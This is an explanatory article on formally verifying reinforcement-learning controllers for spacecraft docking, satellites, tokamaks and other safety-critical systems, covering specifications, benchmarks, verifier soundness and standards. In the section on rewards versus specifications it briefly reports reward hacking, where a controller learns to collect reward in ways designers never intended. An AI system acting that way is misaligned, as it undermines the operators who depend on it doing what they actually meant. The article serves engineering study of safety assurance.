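# Verifying, interpreting and debugging reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical systems

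## Learned controllers and what it means to check them

A controller is the part of a machine that repeatedly reads sensors and sets actuators to make the machine do what its operators want. On a satellite, it turns the measured orientation into commands for the motors that rotate the craft, and in a fusion experiment, the measured position of the plasma into voltages for magnet coils. Control engineers have traditionally written controllers as short formulas that they can analyse mathematically. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, instead produces a controller by trial and error. A neural network acts on a simulated system millions of times, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights to favour the actions that scored well.

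A learned controller often works, but nobody programmed its behavior by hand, and nobody can tell from its thousands of weights how it will act in a situation that training did not cover. Where a wrong action can wreck a spacecraft or injure people, someone has to show that the controller is safe before it is used. The techniques for doing so draw on control theory, machine learning and, above all, formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program meets a stated requirement.

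### How training produces a controller

Reinforcement learning describes a task by its states, actions and rewards. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, the action is what the controller outputs, and the reward is a score that a formula assigns to each step. Machine-learning researchers use the word "policy" for the rule that maps each state to an action. For control engineers that rule is the controller, and the physical system it steers is the plant. Training searches for the policy with the largest value of

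$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $H$ is the number of steps in one practice run (an episode), and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over starting states and random disturbances. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a satellite controller that flew in 2025. The controller is a network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, by speeding up or slowing down three internal flywheels. Each second it receives 39 numbers, including the orientation error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, and outputs three torque commands. The reward is highest when the satellite points within about 1° of its target, smaller while it approaches, and negative while it turns away. Fast rotation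 and jerky commands also lower the reward. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and one decision per second, a reward 14 seconds ahead counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute ahead for about 5 percent. A failure that takes minutes to develop therefore hardly affects the sum that training maximises.

The team used a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm. It runs the current network in the simulator with some randomness added to the actions, compares the reward that followed each action with a second network's prediction, and makes actions more probable if their reward exceeded the prediction. A cap on the size of each update prevents one unlucky batch of runs from ruining the policy. InnoCube's wheel controller trained for 500 million simulated steps in basic training and a billion more in its final round. The team also varied the simulated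 satellite from run to run (its moments of inertia by up to 15 percent, for example) so that the network would not depend on one set of physical values.

After training, the engineers freeze the weights and load the network onto the machine. In InnoCube's case, the network is a file of about 105 kilobytes that the on-board processor evaluates in 38 milliseconds. The engineers also switch off the randomness used in training, so the same input always gives the same output. The network is then a fixed mathematical function, which is necessary for proving anything about it.

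### The closed loop

A controller and its plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state that determines the next action. A digital controller works in discrete steps. At each step it reads the state, computes one action and holds that action constant until the next reading, which engineers call sample-and-hold. InnoCube's controller acts once a second, while its simulator computed the physics ten times a second. Plasmas need faster control. Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, used data at 20-millisecond intervals from DIII-D, a US tokamak (a doughnut-shaped magnetic fusion device).

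Nothing corrects the machine between readings. It may stay within a speed limit at every reading but exceed it in between, and a check that covers only the readings will miss the violation.

### The docking task

Researchers who try to prove learned controllers safe often use the same small problem, docking two spacecraft in two dimensions. Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues published it as a benchmark in 2022. It is one of a series of test problems from a US research programme, described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025). One spacecraft, called the chief, is at the origin of a coordinate system that moves with it around the Earth. The other, a 12 kg craft called the deputy, must fly to the chief.

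Four numbers make up the state: the deputy's position $(x, y)$ and its velocity $(\dot{x}, \dot{y})$. The action consists of two thrusts, $F_x$ and $F_y$. In the version that *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) sets out, each lies between −1 and 1 newton and stays constant for one second. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, write the motion as

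$$\ddot{x} = 2n\dot{y} + 3n^2x + \frac{F_x}{m}, \qquad \ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

with $m = 12$ kg and $n = 0.001027$ radians per second. The constant $n$ is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth, and it corresponds to one orbit in about 102 minutes. The $x$ axis points away from the Earth and the $y$ axis along the orbit. These are the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation that holds while the two craft are close together. The orbital terms are weak: 100 m from the chief along $x$, the term $3n^2x$ comes to about 0.0003 m/s², against 0.083 m/s² from a thruster at full power. Because the equations are linear and the thrust is constant within each second, a formula gives the next state exactly. The difficulty of analysing the loop comes from the network and from the number of times it acts.

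The deputy must also keep to a speed limit that tightens as it comes closer:

$$v \;\le\; 0.2 + 2n\,d$$

Here $v$ is the deputy's speed in metres per second and $d$ is its straight-line distance from the chief in metres. The limit is 0.2 + 0.2054, or about 0.405 m/s, at 100 m and 0.2 + 0.0103, or about 0.210 m/s, at 5 m. The constant 0.2 is the highest speed at which docking counts as safe. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) relates the slope to the ellipses that a deputy follows around the chief with its thrusters off. On such an ellipse, $x = a\sin nt$ and $y = 2a\cos nt$, so the speed never exceeds $2n$ times the distance and a coasting deputy stays within the limit. The margin is small under thrust, since one second at full power along one axis changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s, about two fifths of the limit at 5 m.

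Mandal and colleagues report that in the original benchmark, the deputy starts up to 150 m away and has to enter a circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. Even a straight approach at the speed limit throughout takes about 450 seconds, or about 450 consecutive decisions. Other versions are easier to finish. *Investigating the Impact of Choice* counts the deputy as docked at 10 m, and *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) at 20 m. Some researchers also shrink the starting region to make proofs feasible. Because of these differences, a result for one version may not hold for another.

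### Why a high reward does not establish safety

Training maximises average reward, but a safety requirement must hold in every case. In the docking reward from *Investigating the Impact of Choice*, the deputy loses 0.01 points at each step for every metre per second above the speed limit, and 1 point for a crash. A deputy that flies 0.1 m/s too fast for a hundred steps loses 0.1 points. If the faster approach gains more than that elsewhere in the reward, training will favour it. Rare crashes also have little effect on the average. If one run in ten thousand ends in a crash, the penalty lowers the mean score by 0.0001.

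More test runs help, but the states form a continuum, and any number of runs samples only some of it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out a further difficulty, which image classifiers do not have: in a closed loop, a policy's actions affect which states it will encounter. A slightly wrong action moves the plant to a state slightly outside the training experience, where the next action may be worse. A policy can therefore withstand small disturbances at every step and still violate safety over a long run. In the docking task, a constant thrust error of 0.01 newtons, one percent of full thrust, produces 0.083 m/s of unwanted speed and about 4 m of displacement after 100 seconds if no later action corrects it.

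Simulators also omit some of the behaviour of real hardware. After switch-on, InnoCube's flywheels did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds, and the delay was different and unpredictable for each wheel. Once, a measured wheel speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute with no change in the satellite's orientation. The simulator included neither effect. The network handled both, although an unresponsive wheel delayed one manoeuvre, which took 132 seconds to settle.

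Physics simulators do not reliably model the temperature and rotation of the plasma in the DIII-D tokamak, so Sonker and colleagues trained their controller in an ensemble of 25 neural networks fitted to about 16,000 past experiments. The measurements in that archive are smooth reconstructions made after each experiment, whereas live sensor signals are noisy, so the team had to train another network to imitate the live signals. A property of the controller proved in this simulator would hold for the 25 networks, but extending it to the real plasma would require a further argument that the plasma behaves as they predict.

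### Learned controllers in service

Several operators have nonetheless put such controllers on real machines. The InnoCube satellite made its first manoeuvre under the network's control on 30 October 2025 and settled within 1° of its target on all three axes after 114 seconds. In December it repeated one manoeuvre six times in a row, settling in 44 to 96 seconds. A separate program, which Djebko and colleagues call the Safety Cage, monitors the telemetry and switches the network off if, for instance, the satellite turns faster than 20° per second about any axis.

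On 27 May 2025, a network steered Astrobee, a cube-shaped flying robot, through eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes on the International Space Station. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first attempt to return to the dock failed, for reasons the team could not determine. On-board software detected that the position error was too large and gave control back to the robot's standard controller, and a second attempt succeeded. The network was less accurate than the standard controller throughout the test campaign, and the paper leaves verifiable safety guarantees to future research.

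*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more than ten fusion experiments in which a neural network kept the plasma at its intended height. Without control, any vertical displacement of such a plasma grows exponentially. Across seven representative runs, the mean error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with the conventional controller, and the network required less control effort from the coils.

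Process plants have gone furthest towards using learned controllers permanently, though the evidence comes from the vendor. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, announced that several such controllers now run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam, but a detailed evaluation is still under way. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a plant simulator, then connected them to the production control system so the plant's existing safety functions stayed in place. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a controller of the same type has operated two valves at an ENEOS Materials plant for years.

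Much of the protection in these cases comes from components outside the network, such as the Safety Cage or Astrobee's fallback controller. A handful of flights or plasma shots can show that a learned controller works under the conditions tested, but not that it works from every state it may encounter.

### Verifying, interpreting and debugging

Verifying a controller means checking whether the closed loop meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of the starting states, the assumptions and the required behaviour, and writing a good one is a task in itself. For docking, we might check whether the deputy keeps to the speed limit from every starting point within 150 m.

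Interpreting the controller means working out what the network computes in terms a person can follow, such as which of the four state variables makes it brake at 5 m, or whether a short list of rules would brake in the same places. Debugging starts from an observed failure and looks for its cause and for a change that removes it without causing new ones. The fault may lie in the reward, the simulator, states that training seldom visited, or the specification itself. Success at one of these tasks does not bring success at the others, because it is possible to verify a network that nobody understands, and even a clear explanation doesn't prove how the network behaves in states it glosses over.

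A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a specification holds, and it can return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the property holds for every state in the given set. "Falsified" means that the verifier found a counterexample, a specific state or run that breaks the property, which engineers can replay. "Unknown" means that it stopped without a proof or a counterexample. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) stresses that programs that only search for counterexamples are good at exposing bugs, but that failing to find one does not prove that the property holds.

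The verdict "unknown" is common because most verifiers compute over-approximations, sets that contain every possible value and perhaps some impossible ones. Suppose the highest speed the deputy can reach at 5 m is 0.19 m/s and the limit is 0.210. An upper bound of 0.205 proves that the limit holds. A coarser bound of 0.23 does not settle whether it holds, since the excess might be real or might come from the approximation. Marzari and colleagues explain that the usual remedy is to split the set of states into smaller pieces, on which the bounds are tighter, until every piece has a definite answer. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

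A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when the property is false in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite verdict. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Soundness is still essential for safety work, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous controller, whereas incompleteness only creates extra work.

A proof about the model may not hold for the real spacecraft. A sound proof about the docking equations assumes that the thrusters deliver exactly the commanded force. It does not cover a thruster that stays unresponsive for 20 seconds, as InnoCube's wheels did, unless the specification allows for such a failure.

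Claims of completeness need similar care. Marzari and colleagues list the verifier Marabou as sound and complete, and α,β-CROWN, another widely used verifier, as complete when it splits exhaustively. Both classifications apply to a single evaluation of the network, with one set of possible inputs and one set of possible outputs. Methods that follow the closed loop step by step must start each step from the previous step's over-approximation, so the over-approximation grows with the number of steps. An approach from 150 m takes about 450 steps.

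## Turning a safety requirement into a checkable specification

A verifier's result applies only to the specification it checked. Engineers may understand "The deputy must not approach too fast", but a checkable specification must state where the deputy may start, which speed is too fast at each distance, how long the rule applies and which disturbances may push the craft off course. The disturbances are assumptions, and changing an assumption can reverse the result even when the requirement and the controller stay the same.

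### The parts of a specification

Every year, research groups run their verification tools on a shared set of closed-loop problems in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes the latest round, in which groups tried four tools on twelve benchmarks, including the docking task.

The starting set contains every state in which a run may begin. In the competition's docking benchmark, both position coordinates lie between 70 and 106 m and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. These ranges barely fit within the speed limit. The fastest start is 0.396 m/s, and the limit at the nearest starting position, 99 m from the chief, is 0.403 m/s. A velocity range of ±0.29 m/s would have included states that break the limit before the controller acts, so no controller could have passed.

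The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur. For docking, these are the states in which the deputy exceeds the speed limit for its distance from the chief, so 0.3 m/s is safe at 60 m and unsafe at 40 m. The goal set contains the states that the controller has to reach. In the original docking task, this is the circle of radius 0.5 m around the chief. The competition's version has no goal set, so a controller that held the deputy 99 m away would satisfy it.

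The time horizon is the period over which the requirement applies. In the docking benchmark it is 40 seconds, but the deputy would need about 340 seconds to reach the chief even from the nearest starting point at the highest permitted speed. A proof would therefore cover only the early part of the approach, when the deputy is still more than 80 m away. In another benchmark, a simple model of a car must enter a small goal region within 10 seconds. Simulations by the JuliaReach team, whose tool is one of the four, show the car arriving only at the last moment, so a slightly shorter deadline would make it fail.

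Disturbance bounds limit the forces and errors that the model does not account for. The same car model has an unknown error in its acceleration of at most 0.0001 in either direction. The JuliaReach team treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run. The last assumptions are about other people, such as a driver ahead or a pilot who receives the controller's advice. Equations of motion do not determine what these people will do, so whoever writes the specification has to decide which behavior to allow.

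### Safety, liveness and temporal logic

A safety property requires that a bad state never occurs, so any violation can be shown by a finite run that ends in a bad state. A liveness property requires that a good state eventually occurs. No finite run can show a violation of this property, because a deputy that has not docked after an hour may still dock later. Mandal and colleagues treat docking as a reach-while-avoid task, which combines the two properties by requiring that, from every starting state, the deputy eventually enters the goal set and never enters the unsafe set.

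Temporal logics are notations for such requirements. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The main ones are □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually"), ○ ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In LTL, the docking requirement is

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{unsafe}\;\wedge\;\Diamond\,\text{docked}$$

or "always not unsafe, and eventually docked". A similar formula, ¬unsafe U docked, requires safety only until the deputy docks. After that, the deputy could leave again at any speed.

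LTL treats time as a sequence of steps and the state as a list of true-or-false statements. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends it to measured quantities and continuous time. Each basic statement compares a function of the state with a threshold, and each operator carries a time interval. For example,

$$\Box_{[0,5]}\;\bigl(D - 10 - 1.4\,v \;\ge\; 0\bigr)$$

requires a car travelling at $v$ metres per second to keep a distance $D$ of at least $10 + 1.4v$ metres from the car ahead throughout the next five seconds. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, an STL formula also yields a number, the robustness, which measures how far a run satisfies or violates it. Here the robustness is the smallest margin in metres at any moment of the five seconds, and a negative value means a violation.

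Adding a deadline to a liveness property makes it easier to check. A finite run can show a violation of "dock within 600 seconds", so the requirement is technically a safety property, and a tool that follows the closed loop for a fixed time can determine whether it holds.

### A worked example: following a car that brakes

The STL formula above is the requirement in the competition's adaptive cruise control benchmark. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration ten times a second. The lead car starts 90 to 110 m along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the following car starts 10 to 11 m along it at 30 to 30.2 m/s, so the starting gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 m. The required gap at 30 m/s is 10 + 1.4 × 30 = 52 m. The lead car is under a command to brake at 2 m/s² for the whole five-second run. All four tools verified the requirement, the slowest in about three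 seconds.

The proof is correct, but the result is weaker than it sounds because a controller that never reacts to the car ahead would pass the same check. The lead car takes a moment to build up its braking, then slows to about 23 m/s and covers about 139 m in the five seconds. A following car that held 30.2 m/s would cover 151 m, so the smallest possible gap would be 79 + 139 − 151 = 67 m, still 15 m more than required. It would break the requirement after about 6.6 seconds, and after ten seconds the gap would be down to about 5 m. With a ten-second horizon, the benchmark would distinguish a controller that brakes from one that does not.

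Any specification should be tested with a deliberately bad controller before anyone attempts a proof. If the controller passes, the set of starting states is too easy, the horizon is too short or the requirement is too loose.

### Making the docking speed limit linear

Many verifiers accept only linear constraints, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a constant. The docking speed limit is not linear, because speed and distance are each the square root of a sum of squares. Mandal and colleagues approximated both using projections.

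The projection of an arrow onto a direction is the length of its shadow along that direction. The shadow is never longer than the arrow, and the two are equal when the arrow points exactly that way. If we take $N$ evenly spaced directions, one of them lies within an angle $\pi/N$ of any given arrow, so the longest shadow is at least $\cos(\pi/N)$ times the arrow's true length. For an arrow $u = (u_1, u_2)$, this gives a lower and an upper estimate:

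$$\text{under}(u)=\max_{i=1,\dots,N}\left(u_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{N}+u_2\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{N}\right)\;\le\;\|u\|\;\le\;\frac{\text{under}(u)}{\cos(\pi/N)}=\text{over}(u)$$

Each projection is linear, and a verifier such as Marabou can handle the maximum of several linear expressions. Mandal and colleagues used $N = 400$. By symmetry, they needed only the 101 directions in one quadrant, applied to the absolute values of the coordinates. They then defined the unsafe region as

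$$\text{over}(\dot{x},\dot{y})\;>\;0.2+2n\cdot\text{under}(x,y)$$

which overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance. Both errors make a state more likely to count as unsafe, so every state that truly breaks the limit is in this region, together with a few that do not. The reverse choice would leave some truly unsafe states out, and a verifier could then return "verified" for a controller that passes through them. An enlarged region can only produce false alarms, which engineers can recognise by putting the reported state into the original formula.

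With 400 directions, the enlargement amounts to only about 0.00002 m/s of permitted speed at 100 m. With eight, the upper estimate could exceed the true speed by 8 percent. The fastest start at the nearest corner of the competition's box would then be estimated at 0.429 m/s, above the limit of 0.403 m/s, so the check would fail immediately even though the true speed is legal.

Unlike an unsafe region, a goal region can safely be made smaller but not larger. Mandal and colleagues replaced the docking circle with a square of side 0.7 m that fits inside it, so any deputy spacecraft that reaches the square has also reached the circle.

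No tool in the 2026 competition verified the docking benchmark for its full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the curved speed limit, the only requirement of its kind among the twelve benchmarks. The curved limit may not be the only cause, because the sets computed by one tool, CORA, also grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, and a linear limit would not prevent that.

### Assumptions that decide the verdict

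VerticalCAS, another of the benchmarks, is based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Once a second, a neural network picks one of nine advisories for the pilot, such as "do not descend". The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical distance between them must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

After the advisory "do not descend", the pilot may accelerate upwards at a quarter, seven twenty-fourths or a third of gravity (8.05, 9.39 or 10.73 ft/s²). The full specification covers every choice the pilot could make. Some tools cannot handle all of these choices efficiently, so the benchmark also allows two simpler versions. In one, the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and in the other, the worst case, the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. For a starting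 climb rate of −22.5 ft/s, the tools CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the middle version and falsified the worst-case one.

A difference of about 4 percent of gravity between two pilots' accelerations can decide whether a violation occurs. Suppose the intruder starts 129 feet below and, from the first second, the network advises against descending. With the middle acceleration, the distance shrinks to about 103 feet after two seconds and then grows. With the weakest acceleration, it is 100.1 feet after two seconds and 97.7 feet after three, which is a violation.

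The falsification also holds for the full specification, since a real pilot may respond weakly, but the proof covers only pilots who respond as assumed. JuliaReach ran only the middle version, so its results show "verified" at −22.5 and don't reveal the failure. Both versions passed at −19.5, but this is still not a proof for every pilot. Each advisory depends on the state the pilot's last choice produced, so taking the choice that looks worst at each second does not necessarily produce the worst run.

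In the single pendulum benchmark, the verdict depends on whether the controller is assumed to update its torque at intervals or continuously. The controller has to bring a rod that starts 1 to 1.175 radians from the vertical to between 0 and 1 radian within half a second, and keep it there for another half-second. It sets a torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant until the next update. Under this sample-and-hold rule, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, does not support held commands and models the controller as reacting continuously. In a simulation of that model from the upper corner of the starting set, the rod missed the half-second deadline, so the verdict was "falsified".

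The sample-and-hold controller probably does better than continuous feedback because a held torque lags slightly behind the pendulum. If the network reduces its torque as the rod returns, the lagging torque pushes a little harder and the rod arrives sooner. Whatever the cause, the two results concern different closed loops, and only the sample-and-hold result applies to a digital controller with that update rate.

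### Rewards, specifications and what people meant

With a reward such as the one for docking, a gain in one part of a run can offset a violation in another, whereas a run either satisfies a specification or violates it. The controller may also learn to collect reward in ways the designers never intended, which is known as reward hacking.

Some requirements cannot be written as a score for the current state. If a robot has to visit two offices in turn, the right move in the corridor depends on which office it visited last. Manganaris and colleagues describe how an automaton, an abstract machine that changes its internal state as events occur, can keep track of the last visit. Every LTL formula has an equivalent automaton.

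A precise specification can still fail to express what people meant. For example, the rule that a robot must never be in a conference room while the room is busy is □(busy ⇒ ¬inside). Without the brackets, the formula becomes □busy ⇒ ¬inside, which means only that if the room stays busy for ever, the robot is not inside at the first moment, so a robot could satisfy it and still interrupt every meeting.

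Units can be wrong in the same way. The 2026 competition report lists the VerticalCAS advisories as climbs and descents of at least 1500 or 2500 feet per second, but such advisories use feet per minute, and 1500 feet per second is faster than sound. A tool that used the printed units would model a pilot who never reaches the advised rate and therefore never stops accelerating.

Sometimes the provable property is weaker than the intended one. Mandal and colleagues wanted to show that the deputy always reaches the chief, but proved only that, from every state in the region they checked, either the distance or the speed decreases within a certain number of steps. It follows that the deputy eventually moves towards the chief, but a deputy that swung back and forth forever, speeding up on the way in and slowing down on the way out, could satisfy the same property. They point out this gap and leave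 the missing step to future work.

Requirements can also contradict each other. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks. One handbook recommends a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other forbids crossing a solid double white line. When a vehicle is parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, a car cannot pass without breaking one of the rules. A verifier would find a violation by every controller that drives past, and the remedy is to decide which rule takes priority.

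### What standards and regulators require

Errors like these often arise when people from different professions work on the same requirement. Fink, Adiego and colleagues write in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that control, process and safety engineers may not be familiar with formal methods, and that misunderstandings are common. They describe a three-step procedure that recent standards documents recommend. First, a safety engineer derives high-level requirements from a risk analysis. A control engineer turns these into concrete limits, such as a maximum temperature, and a formal methods expert encodes the limits for a tool. The group usually has to repeat the steps several times.

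According to Fink and colleagues, three documents recommend formal verification for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. Their legal weight is limited. A PAS (publicly available specification) is preliminary, and a TR (technical report) provides information without setting requirements.

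Process plants follow IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems. These systems use separate sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state in an emergency. Fink and colleagues report that, as of 2025, the standard did not cover neural networks in this role. A learned controller can still run the process in normal operation with a conventional safety system as a safeguard, as in Yokogawa's installation at the Fadhili gas plant.

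Aviation regulators are writing rules for machine learning, but they plan to cover reinforcement learning later. In November 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed body of data, and that an extension to reinforcement learning is to follow. The comment period ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, the agency had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal was to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. However, EASA did include reinforcement learning in draft technical guidance that it released for comment in June 2026.

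The matching industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and its US counterpart, SAE International, are writing it jointly as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but the web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate document, due in June 2027, will examine where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning.

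The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2024), distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing in operation. A docking network with frozen weights is learned AI. The regulator's principles are to proceed in small steps and use existing regulation as far as possible. Under existing software rules, however, developers are expected to trace code back to requirements, and no individual weight in a network corresponds to a requirement. The final report of a US research project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

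## Designing the task and the training so that the controller can be checked

Engineers often wait until training has finished before trying to prove that the controller meets its requirement. By then the network may be too large to analyse, or its behavior may break the requirement. Design for verification means choosing the controller's inputs, the reward, the network and the training method with the proof in mind. Some of these choices reduce performance, and some make the proof easier only because they make the task easier.

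The docking controller is a well-documented example. Mandal and colleagues began with the benchmark's original network, which has two hidden layers (rows of neurons between the inputs and the outputs) of 256 neurons each. They tried to prove that either the deputy's distance from the chief or its speed always decreases within a certain number of steps. The checks were slow, and in many regions Marabou found counterexamples for every number of steps they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy starts almost at rest about 0.74 m from the chief, and the controller steers it steadily away, turning it around only after many steps. Because the property was false for this network, no verifier could have proved it, so the group changed the task, the reward and the network, and trained again.

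### What the controller observes

Besides the four state variables, the original controller received the deputy's speed and the speed limit at its current distance, both of which can be computed from the state variables. Mandal and colleagues removed these two inputs because a network that receives the speed limit is more likely to learn irregular trajectories, which make it harder to prove that the deputy arrives.

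Leaving the speed and the speed limit out of the network's inputs also simplifies verification. If they are included, the verifier must either model the square roots used to compute them or treat them as free inputs. In the second case, it also checks impossible combinations, such as a speed of 0.3 m/s with both velocity components at zero. The drawback of leaving them out is that the network must compute from the other four inputs whether the speed exceeds the limit.

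Removing the inputs is not enough by itself to make a controller checkable. The docking controller in the ARCH-COMP competition also receives only position and velocity, and its trainers replaced the hard cut-off on its thrust commands with a smooth one. But it kept the two layers of 256 neurons, and none of the competition's tools has verified it for the full set of starting states.

The choice of coordinates also affects how easily a controller can be verified. Mandal and colleagues first trained a controller on polar coordinates, the distance $r$ from the chief and the direction $\theta$, because "the deputy comes closer" then simply means that $r$ decreases. Training worked with new settings, but the proof failed because the equations of motion are linear in $x$ and $y$ but highly nonlinear in $r$ and $\theta$. They tried a tool that encloses curves between straight lines, found the result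 too complex to use, and went back to $x$ and $y$.

### Where episodes start

The largest change was to the starting positions, which the group restricted to within 5 m of the chief instead of 150 m. This makes the problem itself easier, because the starting circle has 1/900 of the area and an approach at the speed limit takes about 22 decisions instead of 450. Mandal and colleagues describe the return to larger distances as ongoing research.

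A smaller starting region can also leave out real failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* reports that 95.2 percent of 1,000 simulated runs of the competition's docking controller from a circle of 130 m radius were safe. Every run from the smaller region chosen for verification was safe. Because some runs from the full circle were unsafe, no tool can prove the controller safe for the whole circle, though a proof for the smaller region may be possible.

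One change made the task harder by counting a training episode as a success only when the deputy came within 0.25 m of the chief, instead of 0.5 m. This improved the controller's behavior close to the target. A deputy that reaches this training target is at least 0.1 m inside the square used as the goal in the proof. A training target stricter than the specification leaves the proof some room for over-approximation.

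### The reward

The original reward included a term for coming closer in a straight line. To avoid the square root in that distance, Mandal and colleagues wrote their property in terms of the Manhattan distance $D = |x| + |y|$, which consists of straight pieces. They then changed the reward to match:

$$R_t = 2\left(2^{-D_t/5}-2^{-D_{t-1}/5}\right)+2\left(2^{-D_t/0.5}-2^{-D_{t-1}/0.5}\right)$$

Here $D_t$ is the Manhattan distance in metres at step $t$. The first bracket rewards progress over several metres and the second over the last half-metre. A step that brings the deputy 0.2 m closer earns about 0.03 points from 5 m away and about 0.37 points from 0.5 m away. Moving away loses as many points as coming back regains, so apart from discounting, a detour earns nothing.

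The deputy can reduce one of the two distances while increasing the other. If it moves from $(3, 0)$ to $(2.9, 0.2)$, its straight-line distance falls from 3 to 2.91 m while its Manhattan distance rises from 3 to 3.1 m. Training with the old reward would favour this step, and the verifier could then report it as a violation.

The other reward terms, for success, failure, speeding and thruster use, stayed the same. The retrained controller flies almost directly to the chief from the starting state of the earlier counterexample. Mandal and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new reward, though they compare only the original and final networks and do not test each change separately.

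### Network size and activation function

A neuron computes a sum of its inputs, weighted by learned values, and applies a fixed activation function to it. The original network used tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The redesigned network uses ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Most network verifiers support ReLU because its graph consists of two straight lines. A verifier such as Marabou can consider two cases for each neuron, one for each line. Once the case is fixed for every neuron, the whole network is a linear function.

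The number of combinations can double with each neuron, so the size of the network matters a great deal. Mandal and colleagues cut each of the two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, which reduced the total from 512 to 40. The reduction is multiplied when a property covers several steps, because the verifier then needs one copy of the network per step. Some regions in the docking proof required 12 steps, and 12 copies of the small network contain 480 neurons, fewer than one copy of the original.

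The group describes 20 neurons per layer as a good balance between verification time and the ability to learn the task. That judgement applies to starts within 5 m, and a 150 m approach may need a larger network. With all the changes, Marabou proved the property for positions up to 25 m from the chief along each axis, well beyond the region where training episodes began.

ReLU does not help every kind of tool. JuliaReach pushes whole sets of states through the network without separating the cases. In a competition benchmark about a cart on a spring, its team split the starting set for a ReLU controller into 240 boxes to keep the error under control, and the proof took 66 seconds. Two controllers with smoother sigmoid or tanh functions needed no splitting and took about 0.1 seconds each. Those two had a different requirement and half as many decisions to cover, so the activation function explains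 only part of the difference.

### The control period

A controller that acts more often can correct errors sooner, but the verifier then has more steps to follow. In the competition's CartPole benchmark, the controller balances a pole on a cart and makes a decision every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 in all. The other eleven benchmarks require between 10 and 50. Only CORA verified CartPole, and only after its team shrank the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency explains the difficulty.

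The physics of the system limits how long the control period can be. If the docking controller acted every three seconds, one full-thrust command from rest would bring the deputy to 0.25 m/s, above the limit for docking. Engineers would have to weaken the thrusters or restrict the commands, and the approach would become slower or less precise. The period is also part of the specification, as the single pendulum benchmark showed, so engineers should settle it before training.

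### Training on sets of states

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network at individual states, but a verifier works with sets of states. If a small set of states leads to a wide range of actions, the next set of states is larger. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the range of actions for sets of states during training and penalise wide ranges.

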